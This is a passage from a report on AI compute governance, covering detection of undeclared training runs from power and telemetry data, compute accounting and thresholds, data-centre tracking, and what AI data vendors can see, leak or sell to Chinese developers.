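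Only one of the eight disguises tested against the simulated meter seriously weakened the detector. The strongest form of that disguise concealed training in 73% of five-minute recordings, but the detector still caught 87% of such runs within a day. In a small experiment with a real model, the two versions of the disguise needed 93% and 267% more compute to train the model equally well. Nobody knows whether the increase would be as large for a frontier model.

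The simulation's false-alarm rate deserves less confidence than its detection rate. Kimpson and colleagues took their model of training power from published measurements, but they had to build the inference model themselves and could not check it against a real facility. The detector also responds to any load with a regular cycle. They simulated five non-training loads, including an oscillating power controller, a repetitive non-AI program and an inference service with regular bursts of requests, and three versions of the test each classified all five as training in at least 97% of cases. Ordinary work, such as a company running a model over millions of documents overnight, may also have such a cycle.

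A real installation would face two more practical problems. The simulated detector searched for cycles lasting between about 0.6 and 3.3 seconds, but some real cycles last much longer, so a working system would have to search a wider range of cycle lengths and watch for longer. Data centres may also start to smooth their power draw for the sake of the grid, and *EasyRider* proposes equipment for doing so. Smoothing would weaken the signal at the building's edge even if nobody wanted to hide anything, so the meter would have to move closer to the chips.

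These results somewhat exceed what people expected two years earlier. When Heim and colleagues judged in 2024 that recognising large training jobs was "likely feasible", they relied on studies of scientific computing centres, where classifiers had told AI jobs apart with about 95% accuracy, and they were unsure how well this would carry over. The researchers in those studies had mostly run the jobs themselves, on only a few kinds of hardware. The 2026 work has the same limits, although its nine chip models are an improvement. Scher and Thiergart, also writing in 2024, were more pessimistic. They considered governments that might cheat on a treaty, and thought that classifying chip activity from power readings would probably be difficult, though easier if inspectors could look at the code for a time. Researchers have since measured how much disguising a job helps and found that it often takes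 a lot of computing power, but they have not tested disguises by anyone with a government's resources.

### How many flags would be right

Heim and colleagues also worried that even a 5% error rate might be too high if providers had to report their findings to a regulator. The problem is arithmetical and also applies to more accurate detectors.

Suppose that a provider has 1,000 large jobs whose customers have not declared any training, and that 10 of them are training runs. Apply the rates that Rahman and Tajdari measured. The classifier flags 98.9% of the 10, which is about 10 jobs, and 3.06% of the other 990, which is about 30. The provider now has 40 flags, and three in four are wrong. In general, if p is the share of jobs that are undeclared training, r the recall and f the false-positive rate, then

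share of flags that are right = (r × p) / (r × p + f × (1 − p)).

If 1% of jobs are undeclared training, 25% of flags are correct. If only one job in 1,000 is undeclared training, the figure falls to 3%, although the classifier is no worse. In the researchers' own tests, 97% of flagged windows were training, because well over half of their runs were training runs. Undeclared training would be rare among a provider's jobs, so most flags would fall on innocent customers.

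The recall figure is also too high for this purpose, because a few customers who want to conceal a training run will disguise it. If all 10 used the hardest disguise, and the classifier had not been trained on it, the provider would catch about 4 of them and still have the 30 false flags.

These rates describe 30-second windows, so applying them to whole jobs is a simplification. An innocent job that runs for a day contains 2,880 such windows, and at 3.06% the classifier would flag about 88 of them. A provider would therefore have to judge by the pattern over days rather than by single flags, so that chance errors cancel out. In the simulation by Kimpson and colleagues, a test that accumulated evidence over 24 hours raised a false alarm on only 3 of 2,000 innocent runs. But accumulating evidence does not help with an innocent job that always looks like training, such as processing documents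 in regular batches.

Customer declarations reduce the number of flags a provider has to investigate. Heim and colleagues sketched a process in which the provider asks anyone renting a cluster big enough for a frontier run what it is for, then checks the answer against an automated classification. The provider can then set aside the training runs that customers declared honestly. If another 200 customers were training openly, the classifier would correctly flag about 198 of them as well, and without declarations the provider could not separate these from the 40 flags that might matter. A false declaration is also useful evidence, since a customer who has written "inference" cannot easily claim later that nobody asked.

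A second check on the flagged jobs can then remove most of the mistakes, provided it does not make the same ones. The table uses the simulated power meter as the second check, with 96% detection and 1% false alarms.

| Procedure, for 1,000 jobs of which 10 are undeclared training | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 9.9 | 30.3 | 25% |
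| Classifier alone, all 10 using the hardest disguise | 4.3 | 30.3 | 12% |
| Classifier, then a second check with unrelated errors | 9.5 | 0.3 | 97% |
| Classifier, then a second check that is fooled by a third of the same innocent jobs | 9.5 | 10.0 | 49% |

The last row is probably closer to reality than the one above it. Chip telemetry and a power meter both respond to the rhythm of the work, so a job with an unusually regular rhythm would tend to mislead both. A provider could get a more independent check from other evidence, such as whether the cluster has the fast connections that a large run needs, or how much traffic goes to and from outside users.

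The second check can also be based on the declaration. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded the current of one H200 while it did only the declared work, which was generating text, reading prompts and standing idle. The detector used no examples of training and flagged anything unlike the recording. In a day of tests, it caught all 188 episodes of hidden training, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. Innocent jobs that resemble training can cause false alarms in the other methods, but they would pass this check if they matched their declarations.

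The rate of one alarm in 8.8 hours was for a single chip. If it held across a cluster of 1,000, staff would get more than 100 alarms an hour, so they would have to look for alarms that many chips raise together. Errors in the recording can also make the detector fail. When Kimpson left idle time out of the recording, the alarm sounded during 99.97% of idle time, a mistake nobody could have overlooked. A different error in assembling the recording made the detector miss all 188 episodes, and a contaminated recording can have the same effect. Feeding the detector a known training job now and then would expose some of these failures, but not all of them.

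A provider that still has doubts can ask the customer to explain, and a phone call would probably be enough for most of the 30 innocent jobs. It could also re-run part of the declared work on a machine that both sides trust, an option Scher and Thiergart discuss for treaties between governments. It would need the customer's code to do this, and very few customers would hand that over just because a classifier had flagged them.

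## Estimating the size of a run and what it says about capability

Knowing that a job is a training run is not very useful without knowing its size, because developers train small models all the time. A compute provider can work out the size from its own records once the job is running. Outsiders can start estimating it before the run begins, because the chips have to be installed first, and a building for several hundred thousand of them takes a year or more to build.

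### Signals that come months or years ahead

The most systematic public record of that construction is Epoch AI's database of AI data centres, which on 3 December 2026 covered an estimated 46% of the world's AI computing capacity (the true figure could be 30% to 79%). Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how its researchers estimate the number of chips at each site. They learn of a site from a news story, a permit or a company announcement, then follow it in satellite images. Free, low-resolution images are enough to date the clearing of the land and the closing of the roofs. Sharper commercial images show the cooling equipment, and since nearly all the electricity that chips consume ends up as heat, the number and size of the fans indicate how much power the chips can draw. At a Google building in Omaha, the researchers counted seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each and calculated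 210.5 megawatts of cooling, almost exactly the figure in a permit document. To estimate the number of chips at a site, they divide the power by the consumption per chip, using what they know about the chips each company has been buying.

The table gives the time between each signal and the day the chips start work.

| Signal | Who has it first | Time until the chips are in use |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud contract or lease | The two parties; the public if one of them files accounts | Often years, though some deals fall through |
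| Power contract | The power company | Up to the full length of construction; some sites start on their own gas turbines |
| Building and air-quality permits | Local government | Up to two or three years |
| Land clearing | Anyone with satellite images | About two years to reach one gigawatt, with a range of 1 to 3.6 years |
| Finished roof | Anyone with satellite images | About 150 days |
| Chip sale | The chip maker | Half a quarter to two quarters |

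The construction times come from Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* and its later work on building speeds. Air-quality permits are also useful. Data centres need them for their diesel generators, and the applications often include blueprints, the number of buildings and the owner's name.

Epoch AI estimates that the main training run for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, lasted between 90 and 165 days, probably starting in May 2024 and ending in September. That left about five months for post-training, testing and launch. If a developer began a run of that length as soon as a new building opened, satellite images would show the finished roof 13 to 15 months before the model's release.

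For sites that set a record for size, Epoch AI expects its estimates of computing capacity to be within a factor of 1.3 of the truth, and its estimates of opening dates to be within three months, 80% of the time. For other sites, the margins are a factor of 1.5 and six months. Some errors are larger. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, the researchers first mistook one kind of cooling unit for another and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of its size. Amazon's standard data centre can hold tens of thousands of chips with no obvious fans outside. Permits describe plans, which can change, as when Microsoft paused the second phase of the Wisconsin site in January 2025, so the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends using images to check permits and company statements.

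The more serious gap for early warning is that observing a data center does not show who uses it. In June 2026, Epoch AI projected that a site called QTS Cedar Rapids would hold the equivalent of 3.5 million H100 chips by November 2027, making it the largest in the world at that date. Epoch's table lists no user for the site.

### Compute accounting

Heim and colleagues gave the name compute accounting to the next step, which turns chips and time into a total for the job:

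total FLOP = number of chips × peak speed of each chip × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the share of the peak speed that the chips really achieve once waiting time is counted. An H100 has a peak speed of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second when it works with 16-bit numbers, and 90 days is about 7.8 million seconds. So 100,000 H100s at 35% utilisation for 90 days perform

100,000 × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 0.35 × 7.8 × 10⁶ ≈ 2.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

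The provider's invoices show the number of chips and the time. Utilisation is harder to estimate, and so is the share of the cluster used for the final run, because some chips will have been running experiments or serving users. The table gives the size of the run, in units of 10²⁶ FLOP, for different values of utilisation and cluster share.

| Utilisation | 30% of the cluster on the final run | 60% | 100% |
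|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.5 |
| 35% | 0.8 | 1.6 | 2.7 |
| 50% | 1.2 | 2.3 | 3.8 |

The same cluster over the same three months could therefore have produced a run of anywhere from 5 × 10²⁵ to 4 × 10²⁶ operations, an eightfold range. Three of the nine results fall below the 10²⁶ threshold that several laws use. A provider that knew only what it had rented out could not tell whether the customer had crossed that threshold.

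Peak speed also depends on the number format. An H100 runs twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, which is why the earlier calculation for a start-up renting 4,000 chips used 1.979 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. Epoch AI believes that most frontier runs now use 8-bit numbers, and at that speed the example gives 5.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A provider may not know the format, because it is set in the customer's code. If a reporting rule doesn't say which format to assume, estimates for the same run could differ by a factor of two. Specialists' round figures differ by about as much. Heim and colleagues wrote that a customer would need around 60,000 H100s for 90 days, at 34% utilisation, to reach 10²⁶ FLOP, but the formula above gives about 38,000.

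A provider can narrow the range by measuring activity on the chip. Heim and colleagues list counters for instructions executed, data flow to and from memory, and power draw, which rises with work but not in proportion. Without these measurements, a customer's total use is still an upper limit on its largest run, and that limit alone rules out nearly every customer. Heim and colleagues also want providers to record the rate of use, not only the total, to help catch runs split between providers.

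Newer chips raise every estimate in the table. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped roughly 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, with the combined computing power of 2 million H100s, or 2.5 H100s per chip. With 100,000 of those chips and the same assumptions as before, the central estimate is 6.7 × 10²⁶ and the range is 1.2 × 10²⁶ to 9.6 × 10²⁶, so every cell is now above 10²⁶. Nvidia reports from its own benchmarks that its GB200 generation trains about three times as fast as the H100 generation, and the GB300 more than four times as fast. A cluster of 100,000 GB200 chips would then reach about 8 × 10²⁶ in 90 days. For clusters of this size, it is now uncertain whether a run passes 10²⁷ rather than whether it passes 10²⁶.

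The ninety-day run length is also an assumption. Developers have been making their runs about 1.4 times as long each year, and Epoch AI expects run length to reach a practical ceiling of around nine months in 2027, after which developers can only grow a run by adding chips. Longer runs give a provider more time to notice them.

Outsiders can use the formula to estimate an upper limit on the size of a run. The largest known AI data centre in November 2026, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, has the computing power of 1.5 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. If all of it worked on one job for 90 days at 35% utilisation, the job would total about 8 × 10²⁷ FLOP, counting 8-bit operations. A run that size is very unlikely, since three companies share the site. But Epoch AI expects no meaningfully larger data centre before the second half of 2027, so a much bigger run before then would have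 to use several sites together.

### From compute to capability

Larger runs generally produce better models. Denain (2025), in *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute*, found that each tenfold increase in training compute was associated with a gain of about 12 percentage points on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and 17 points on the hardest problems in MATH, a collection of competition questions. The best models have since come close to full marks on both, so these trends can't continue much further.

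Epoch AI now tracks AI progress with its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, set so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. When the index launched, a five-point gain corresponded to roughly a doubling in the length of task a model could complete. According to Epoch AI's November 2026 figures, the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, and the best score on the index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024.

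The capability gained from more compute depends on how models are trained. Dividing the index's yearly gain by the yearly growth in compute gives 20 points for each tenfold increase, since a fivefold increase is 0.7 of a tenfold one on a log scale. The same division gives only about 9 points for models without reasoning training, which teaches a model to work through a problem at length before answering. Those models improved by 6 points a year over the same period. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 90% acceleration in the index to April 2024, roughly when reasoning models and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) arrived. The growth rate of the largest runs had not changed much, but developers had found a better use for their compute.

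Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) explains why OpenAI very likely trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, even though GPT-5 was better at many useful tasks, such as coding. Until about September 2024, most developers used 100 times as much compute for initial training as for post-training. New post-training methods then let them cut initial training compute to roughly a tenth and get the same performance. In Epoch AI's illustration, a developer could spend $20 million on initial training and $2 million on post-training to match a model that had cost $200 million and $2 million. Tripling the post-training spending would then improve the model at least as much as tripling the initial training spending.

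A provider watching OpenAI's account would have seen no decline in compute use. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024 and projected about $9 billion for 2025, most of it for experiments. The GPT-4.5 run cost about $1.2 billion even using Epoch AI's highest figures for chips, days and price. The experiments taught OpenAI how to get more out of the final run, so they were a better clue to progress in 2025 than the size of that run, but from outside they look like thousands of separate jobs of no particular size.

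Some of a model's ability also comes from compute used after training. A reasoning model does better on a hard problem when it can write more before it answers, and that extra compute doesn't count towards the training total. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* finds that the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while raw compute grew 2.6-fold, so the same chips are also doing more. It is also unclear what the training total should include. If a developer has a large model write the training text for a small one, the small model's run looks small, although it would have been impossible without the large model.

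### Is compute good enough for a threshold?

*On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, a 2024 paper by Sara Hooker, argues against the thresholds governments were adopting. Hooker, a machine-learning researcher then at the company Cohere, wrote that the relation between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, so a fixed threshold will catch harmless models and miss dangerous ones. She wanted any threshold to change as the field does, and wanted regulators to combine compute with other measures of risk.

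Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defended thresholds the same year in *Training Compute Thresholds*. They accept that compute is a crude proxy, but argue that a developer can estimate it before training starts, a third party can check it, and a high threshold affects only a few rich companies. Tests of what a model can do are a better guide to risk, but nobody can run them before the model exists. Heim and Koessler would therefore use compute to decide which models get a closer look, and something else to decide what their developers must do.

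The two papers are closer than their titles suggest, since Hooker's objection is strongest against a threshold used as the only test. They still disagree about whether a compute filter misses too many capable models, and the evidence since 2024 has mostly supported Hooker. In a note reproduced by Willison (2025), Anthropic stated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10²⁶ FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars, yet Epoch AI counted it among the state-of-the-art models of the time. Epoch AI also estimates that most of the best models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times GPT-4's compute, while the largest runs were growing fivefold a year. Meta's Behemoth, one of those large runs, did not clearly beat its competitors' best models.

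A fixed compute threshold also becomes a less selective filter for regulators as more models exceed it. The first model above 10²⁶ FLOP in Epoch AI's data was xAI's Grok 3, in February 2025. Extrapolating the trend, Epoch AI expected about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030.

Heim and colleagues defend compute as an indicator of capability because they expect new abilities to appear first in models trained with a lot of it, and later in models that need less. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-5 are hard to reconcile with that view only if one counts the final training run alone, since both came from companies with some of the largest research budgets in the field. A threshold on a developer's yearly research compute would have caught OpenAI in both 2024 and 2025, and a provider can measure yearly use more easily than it can pick out a single run. Such a threshold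 is less precise, however, because it identifies companies to watch but gives no date for any particular model.

### What supplier signals got right and wrong

Compute is good evidence that a very large run is under way, but not of who is running it. It supports at most a loose prediction of what the model will be able to do. If a developer with good methods trains on several times more compute than before, the model will probably be better across the board, but no one knows by how much.

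In May 2024 Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, told the company's developer conference about the supercomputers it was building for OpenAI. He gave no numbers but compared the machine behind GPT-3 to a shark, the one behind GPT-4 to an orca, and the newest to a whale. Microsoft was OpenAI's compute provider at the time, so this was a direct signal from a supplier, nine months before GPT-4.5. Epoch AI later used satellite images of Microsoft's cluster in Goodyear, Arizona, and a third party's estimate to put the machine that trained GPT-4.5 at 40,000 to 100,000 H100s. At 35% utilisation, that range and the range of estimates for the run's length imply between 1.1 and 4.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

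So Scott's hint was right about the model's size but a poor guide to how it would be received. Two former employees told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI had originally intended the model to be GPT-5, and the critic Gary Marcus called it "a nothing burger". Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer in *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that he believed OpenAI thought it worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic model. People were disappointed partly because they compared it with reasoning models, which had improved faster by then. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, tmychow fitted a trend to eight Llama 3 models, which differed in little but size because Meta had released them within eight months. GPT-4.5 fell on or above the trend line, so it had improved about as much as ten times more initial training should improve a model.

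xAI's signals came from the owner. Its Colossus data centre near Memphis opened in September 2024 with 100,000 H100s, which Elon Musk advertised on X, and Grok 3 followed five months later. Anyone who took the building as notice of a record run was right. Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, was larger again, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and was still the largest run on Epoch AI's list a year later. Yet Transformer reported that people did not rate it markedly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4, which had taken less initial training. Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University thought xAI had "kind of tried to brute force their way to a result."

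The Stargate site that Oracle runs for OpenAI in Abilene, Texas, had the equivalent of 130,000 H100s running in September 2025 and 250,000 by late December, according to Epoch AI's tracking. In March 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company was training a model there that he hoped would be the best in the world. This was probably GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released on 23 April (Axios, *OpenAI releases "Spud" GPT-5.5 model*, 2026). Some observers had expected a much bigger model. Around the same time, Nvidia disclosed that a cluster of 100,000 GB200 chips it had set up with OpenAI had completed several large training runs. The disclosure came too late to give early warning of those runs.

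Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, also from spring 2026, did better than expected. *Over eight months of progress in two* measures its improvement against the usual pace, and guesses from Anthropic's total supply of chips that the run took about 10²⁷ FLOP. A comment on *My picture of the present in AI* uses the accounting formula to reach a similar figure. It calculates that 300 megawatts of Amazon's Trainium 2 chips, or about 300,000 chips, would perform 1.3 × 10²⁷ operations in three months at 40% utilisation. Neither figure comes from Anthropic. A run of 10²⁷ FLOP was no more than the long-run trend predicted for that date, even though the jump in ability was unusually large.

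The size of the run surprised forecasters. In 2025 You told Transformer not to expect a new run of 10²⁷ FLOP in initial training before 2027. He reasoned that it would take at least 200,000 chips for months, that OpenAI had about 500,000 in total, and that tying up so many for one job would be "pretty irresponsible". If the estimates for Mythos are right, he was off by about a year. His reasoning was sound for the fleets of early 2025, but by the end of that year Anthropic was using the equivalent of 1.19 million H100s, and 200,000 was a sixth of that. Epoch AI published that estimate only in September 2026, months after Mythos. Amazon and Google had records of their shares of that compute while the model was still in training.

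## What data vendors and other service firms can see

Amazon's and Google's records of Anthropic's compute could show roughly how large a model Anthropic was training, but not what it wanted the model to be good at. A data vendor is more likely to know that, because a developer has to specify what it is ordering, such as two thousand accounting problems.

Each leading developer spends roughly $1 billion a year on such orders, according to Hovde (2025) in *Foreign influence risks in the AI data annotation sector*, a paper for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. Scale AI, Surge AI, Turing and Mercor are among the best-known vendors. Mercor, which began in 2023 as a recruitment platform, took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, about 91% of it from companies that build foundation models. Its customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to 茄子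 (2026) in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*. A vendor that serves several rival developers can compare their requests, which none of the developers can do.

### An order from brief to revision

The table follows a typical order for expert-written tasks. Practice varies between vendors, but managers nearly always learn much more than the experts who write the tasks.

| Stage | What the vendor's managers learn | What a contractor learns |
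|---|---|---|
| Developer's brief | Customer, skills wanted, quantity, deadline, budget | Nothing |
| Recruitment | How many experts of each kind the customer will pay for | The profession wanted and the hourly rate |
| Writing tasks and grading rules | The customer's whole standard for good work in a subject | A few pieces of that standard |
| Trying tasks on a model | Where the model fails, across hundreds of tasks | The model's answers to a handful of tasks |
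| Delivery | Whether the customer accepts the work | Usually nothing |
| Revision | What the customer wants more of, or wants made harder | A new project, or the end of the old one |

Recruitment is the only stage outsiders can follow, since vendors have to advertise. TechCrunch's *How AI labs use Mercor to get the data companies won’t share* described a Mercor advertisement in 2025 for the technical head or co-founder of a start-up who "can authorize access to a substantial, production codebase". Mercor wanted the codebase for evaluations and possibly for training. Readers of the advertisement could guess that some developer wanted its models to handle real commercial software, which is larger and messier than textbook exercises.

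A contractor sees more detail than the public but often lacks the context to interpret it. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), an article on a Chinese news portal, follows a writer, called Katya in the article, who joined Mercor. In a chat channel, several hundred people were writing questions that a chatbot's users might ask, an ideal answer to each, and a detailed list of what made it ideal. One task took hours, and other workers then reviewed it. The managers referred to the customer only as "the client", and nobody told Katya what the project was for.

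The project stopped two days after Katya started, and a supervisor announced its cancellation a few days later. She could have told a journalist that somebody had put hundreds of people to work on getting better answers to a certain kind of question, but not who it was or whether the customer had lost interest, changed vendors or collected enough data.

In her next Mercor job she graded conversations between a chatbot and real users, many of them apparently people in Malaysia and Vietnam practising their English. She judged how well the chatbot followed instructions and whether its tone was suitable. This time she saw a model's actual answers, but the model already had users, so seeing them gave little advance notice of AI progress.

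Contractors can learn the most when they work with an unreleased model. Tasks that a model already does well are of little use for training it, so a vendor may have to test them on a recent version before delivery. Contractors who see the unreleased model pass tasks that every public model fails have direct evidence of new ability. This testing is the only stage of a vendor's work on an order when anyone there learns how good the model is, and it happens before the model has trained on the new tasks.

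### Practice environments

Vendors used to sell mostly labels and written answers. According to *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 硅星人, developers now want a task, an environment to do it in, and a verifier that scores the result. For bookkeeping, these might be an instruction to reconcile a month's invoices, a working imitation of accounting software containing an invented company's files, and a program that checks the final ledger. The model attempts the task many times, and training makes the actions in its successful attempts more likely.

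Programming suited this method first because a computer can check whether code runs. No such test exists for a financial analysis or an advertisement, so developers pay professionals to write grading rules instead. These rules are often the most informative part of an order. Someone who reads forty pages on how to grade a merger agreement learns which legal work the developer is targeting and what quality the developer considers good enough.

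Dagher's Lawfare article *America Must Protect Its Training Data* (2026) describes developers returning to a vendor for new environments to fill the gaps that earlier ones left. An order therefore points to something the model does badly today and the developer thinks it can fix, which is good evidence of the direction of progress. How capable the model becomes also depends on its starting ability, how much compute the developer uses to train it in the environment, and how closely the environment resembles real work. The vendor controls only the last of these.

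In a September 2026 guide, described in EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026), Mercor wrote that its specialists had prepared 1,928 tasks to train a version of Qwen, Alibaba's family of models. It reported that the share of 480 separate test tasks the model solved on the first try rose substantially, from 16% to 27%. Someone who had the 1,928 tasks before training could have predicted that Qwen would improve at this kind of work, but could not have calculated by how much.

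The purpose of an order can also be unclear. Vendors sell evaluations as well as training material, so a developer that orders a hundred break-in tasks on a simulated network may want to train a model to attack, train one to defend, or measure what its current model can do. Orders for ordinary programming tasks are even weaker evidence. The newsletter ChinaTalk, whose investigation of American vendors EconoTimes summarised, cautioned that coding work alone does not necessarily give a model hacking skills.

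Job advertisements, like orders placed with data vendors, reveal a developer's plans but not its results. Epoch AI's *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings* examined the vacancies of six Chinese developers in 2026. ByteDance was hiring engineers for Nvidia chips and also favoured applicants who knew Chinese ones, so it was evidently exploring alternatives, but the advertisements did not show how far it had got. Epoch AI also warned that a company may post no vacancy in a field because it already has a team there. Similarly, a developer that stops ordering mathematics problems may have given up on mathematics or may no longer need help with it.

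To test how well data orders predict a model's ability, a researcher would need dated orders matched with the later scores of the models trained on that data. Vendors have the order records and developers have the scores, and both treat this information as a trade secret.

### How an order can mislead

Withholding the customer's name does little to hide the customer's identity inside the vendor. Managers know who pays the invoices, and there are so few big customers that experienced contractors can often guess which one they are working for. Withholding the name works better against outsiders, who would have to identify the customer before they could use anything a contractor told them.

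A bigger problem is that no vendor sees the whole effort. If a developer gives law to one firm, medicine to another and programming to a third, each will think its own subject is the priority. The developer may also write data in-house or have a model generate it. Z Finance's *中国AI最有权力的数据掌舵人* (2026), a Chinese-language survey of the people who run data at eight companies, reports that Chinese developers are moving from in-house supply to outside purchases and synthetic data. ByteDance, which once relied on its own apps and annotators, now buys in bulk around the world. Vendors see more of a developer's work when it buys more data, but they see less when it uses more synthetic data, because a developer that uses a strong model to write practice tasks may need outside experts only to check a sample.

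The size of a data order is a less reliable signal than its subject. Z Finance's *大模型数据的隐秘江湖* (2026) describes fraud in the Chinese market in which a 5-million-yuan order passes through layers of subcontractors until the price is 1.5 to 3 yuan per item. Workers label the first 5% carefully, and the remaining 95% is padding. Counting the items in that contract would overestimate the useful data about twentyfold. Buyers have responded by training a model with and without each vendor's data, comparing the results, and blacklisting vendors whose data makes no difference. A developer may therefore order the same data from three vendors in turn because the first two cheated, which would look like a surge of interest to an outside observer.

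Z Finance also accuses some vendors of selling packages drawn from the same source as well-known benchmarks, so that a customer's score rises without much change in its model. A vendor that saw such an order could correctly predict a better score but overestimate how much the model had improved. Benchmarks can also understate a model's ability. According to 硅星人, OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, a standard programming test, after a check of 138 of its tasks found real faults in 59.4% of them.

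The time between a data order and a release is harder to estimate than the lag between a chip sale and the chips going into service. By Epoch AI's dates, GPT-4.5 was released about five months after its main training run ended, and the developer would have had to use most of its specially ordered data within that period. An order might therefore come a few months before the release. Ready-made packages shorten the interval because the vendor can deliver them at once, and projects like Katya's end without an identifiable release.

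### What has already leaked

Information held by data vendors has leaked several times. According to the Wikipedia article *Surge AI*, two of that company's documents leaked in July 2025. One contained guidelines on training and safety, and the other listed the websites that contractors training Anthropic's models could and could not use. In June 2025, Business Insider reported that Scale AI kept working documents for Google, Meta and xAI in online files that anyone with the link could open. Both leaks linked named customers to particular work, information that vendors withhold from people like Katya, but neither showed how capable a coming model would be.

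Developers' behaviour is further evidence that what vendors know is valuable. When Meta bought a large stake in Scale AI in June 2025, Reuters reported that Google, Scale's biggest customer, planned to leave. Buteau's *The Human Data Supply Chain Behind Frontier AI* recounts that rival developers feared their plans and technical methods would leak. Moving that much work to a new supplier is expensive, so the fear was presumably serious, although it doesn't prove that Meta ever saw a competitor's orders. A similar conflict may be developing in China, where Alibaba was reportedly about to lead an investment of roughly $300 million in the vendor UniPat AI, with Tencent joining.

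The most serious known case is the theft from Mercor in March 2026, though Mercor has confirmed only a small part of the claims about it. It acknowledged a security breach that may have exposed sensitive company and user data, according to QOSHE's *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* (2026), a copy of a Fortune report. The rest comes from Lapsus$, the criminal group that claimed the theft on 30 March and said it had 4 terabytes of material, including profiles of job candidates, video interviews with experts, source code and company secrets. Mercor was paying its contractors more than $1 million a day, and Kannegieter wrote in *Data Hacks and the US-China AI Race* that the stolen data was allegedly on sale for $1 million, without exclusive rights.

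Thieves who are selling data have a reason to exaggerate how much they have. Kannegieter noted that outsiders did not know how much of the stolen data was training data or details of customers' methods, and how much was personal information about the experts. By November, 硅星人 was reporting the 4-terabyte figure as fact.

Meta paused its contracts with Mercor within days, reportedly because the breach might have exposed how developers build their models, and it had not resumed them by late July. Meta knew what it had given Mercor, so its reaction is better evidence that a vendor's files contain something worth protecting than the thieves' advertisement is. But Meta may have paused the contracts as a precaution, before it knew what had been stolen.

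### What Chinese developers asked for

On 5 August 2026 Forbes reported that American vendors were selling to Chinese developers as well as to OpenAI and Anthropic. *The $500M Side Door*, a newsletter article by Roko's Basilisk, describes the investigation in detail. Sales teams went to a machine-learning conference in Seoul expecting to meet their usual American customers and found Chinese developers waiting with requests. Tencent wanted training data on finance, cybersecurity and AI systems that improve themselves.

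Vendors who received the request knew that Tencent was working towards models that could help build better models, whether or not it succeeds. That kind of knowledge would be useful to an early-warning system, but the vendors did not have to tell the American government, and selling the data broke no law.

Forbes' best-known figure is that the six largest Chinese developers spend about $500 million a year with American vendors. Two founders of data-labelling companies supplied the number, which they got from executives at Tencent and ByteDance. It covers data labelling in general as well as practice environments. The individual deals that Forbes described account for only a small part of it. Mercor got about 2% of its second-quarter revenue from Chinese developers, or at most about $12 million based on its half-year accounts. AfterQuery, a smaller vendor, received at least $50 million a year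 from Chinese customers. The rest would have to go to firms such as Surge AI and Turing, which have not published figures for their Chinese customers. Z Finance puts the entire Chinese budget for advanced training data at no more than 2 billion yuan, or about $300 million, although it may be counting fewer kinds of data. Even $500 million for all six companies combined would be half of what Hovde estimated for a single leading developer.

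There is better evidence that the trade exists than of its size. None of the vendors denied it to Forbes. Mercor declined to comment, while AfterQuery and Surge AI said they do not disclose customers. In November ChinaTalk named nine vendors, though the evidence varied by vendor. It said data it had reviewed indicated that Mercor had sold programming environments to Alibaba, but it did not establish that any vendor had sold environments for cybersecurity or biology. Osawa's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* reports that Mercor plans to open an office in Asia in 2027, partly to win more Chinese customers.

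The Chinese developers often buy a standard package. According to Roko's Basilisk, a vendor works out how to produce a certain kind of data on custom projects for OpenAI or Anthropic, then sells a general version to several customers. The grading rules and selection of problems give buyers some idea of what the American developers were working on when they placed the original orders. The founders of Scale AI and Micro1, which compete with Mercor, have attacked its sales to Chinese developers. Куликова reported in *Миллиардеры ИИ-рынка поссорились из-за Mercor* that Mercor's chief executive rejected the accusation that the company was helping to copy American models.

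Dagher wants the US government to stop these sales and argues that it can do so without a new law. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act already lets the president restrict foreign transactions in a national emergency, and the Justice Department uses that power to limit bulk sales of Americans' personal data to countries such as China. That rule doesn't cover most AI training data. Dagher proposes that the president issue a new order and that the department's National Security Division then write a rule on "covered AI development services". The rule would list the foreign developers it applies to and the kinds of data it covers, from experts' worked reasoning to practice environments.

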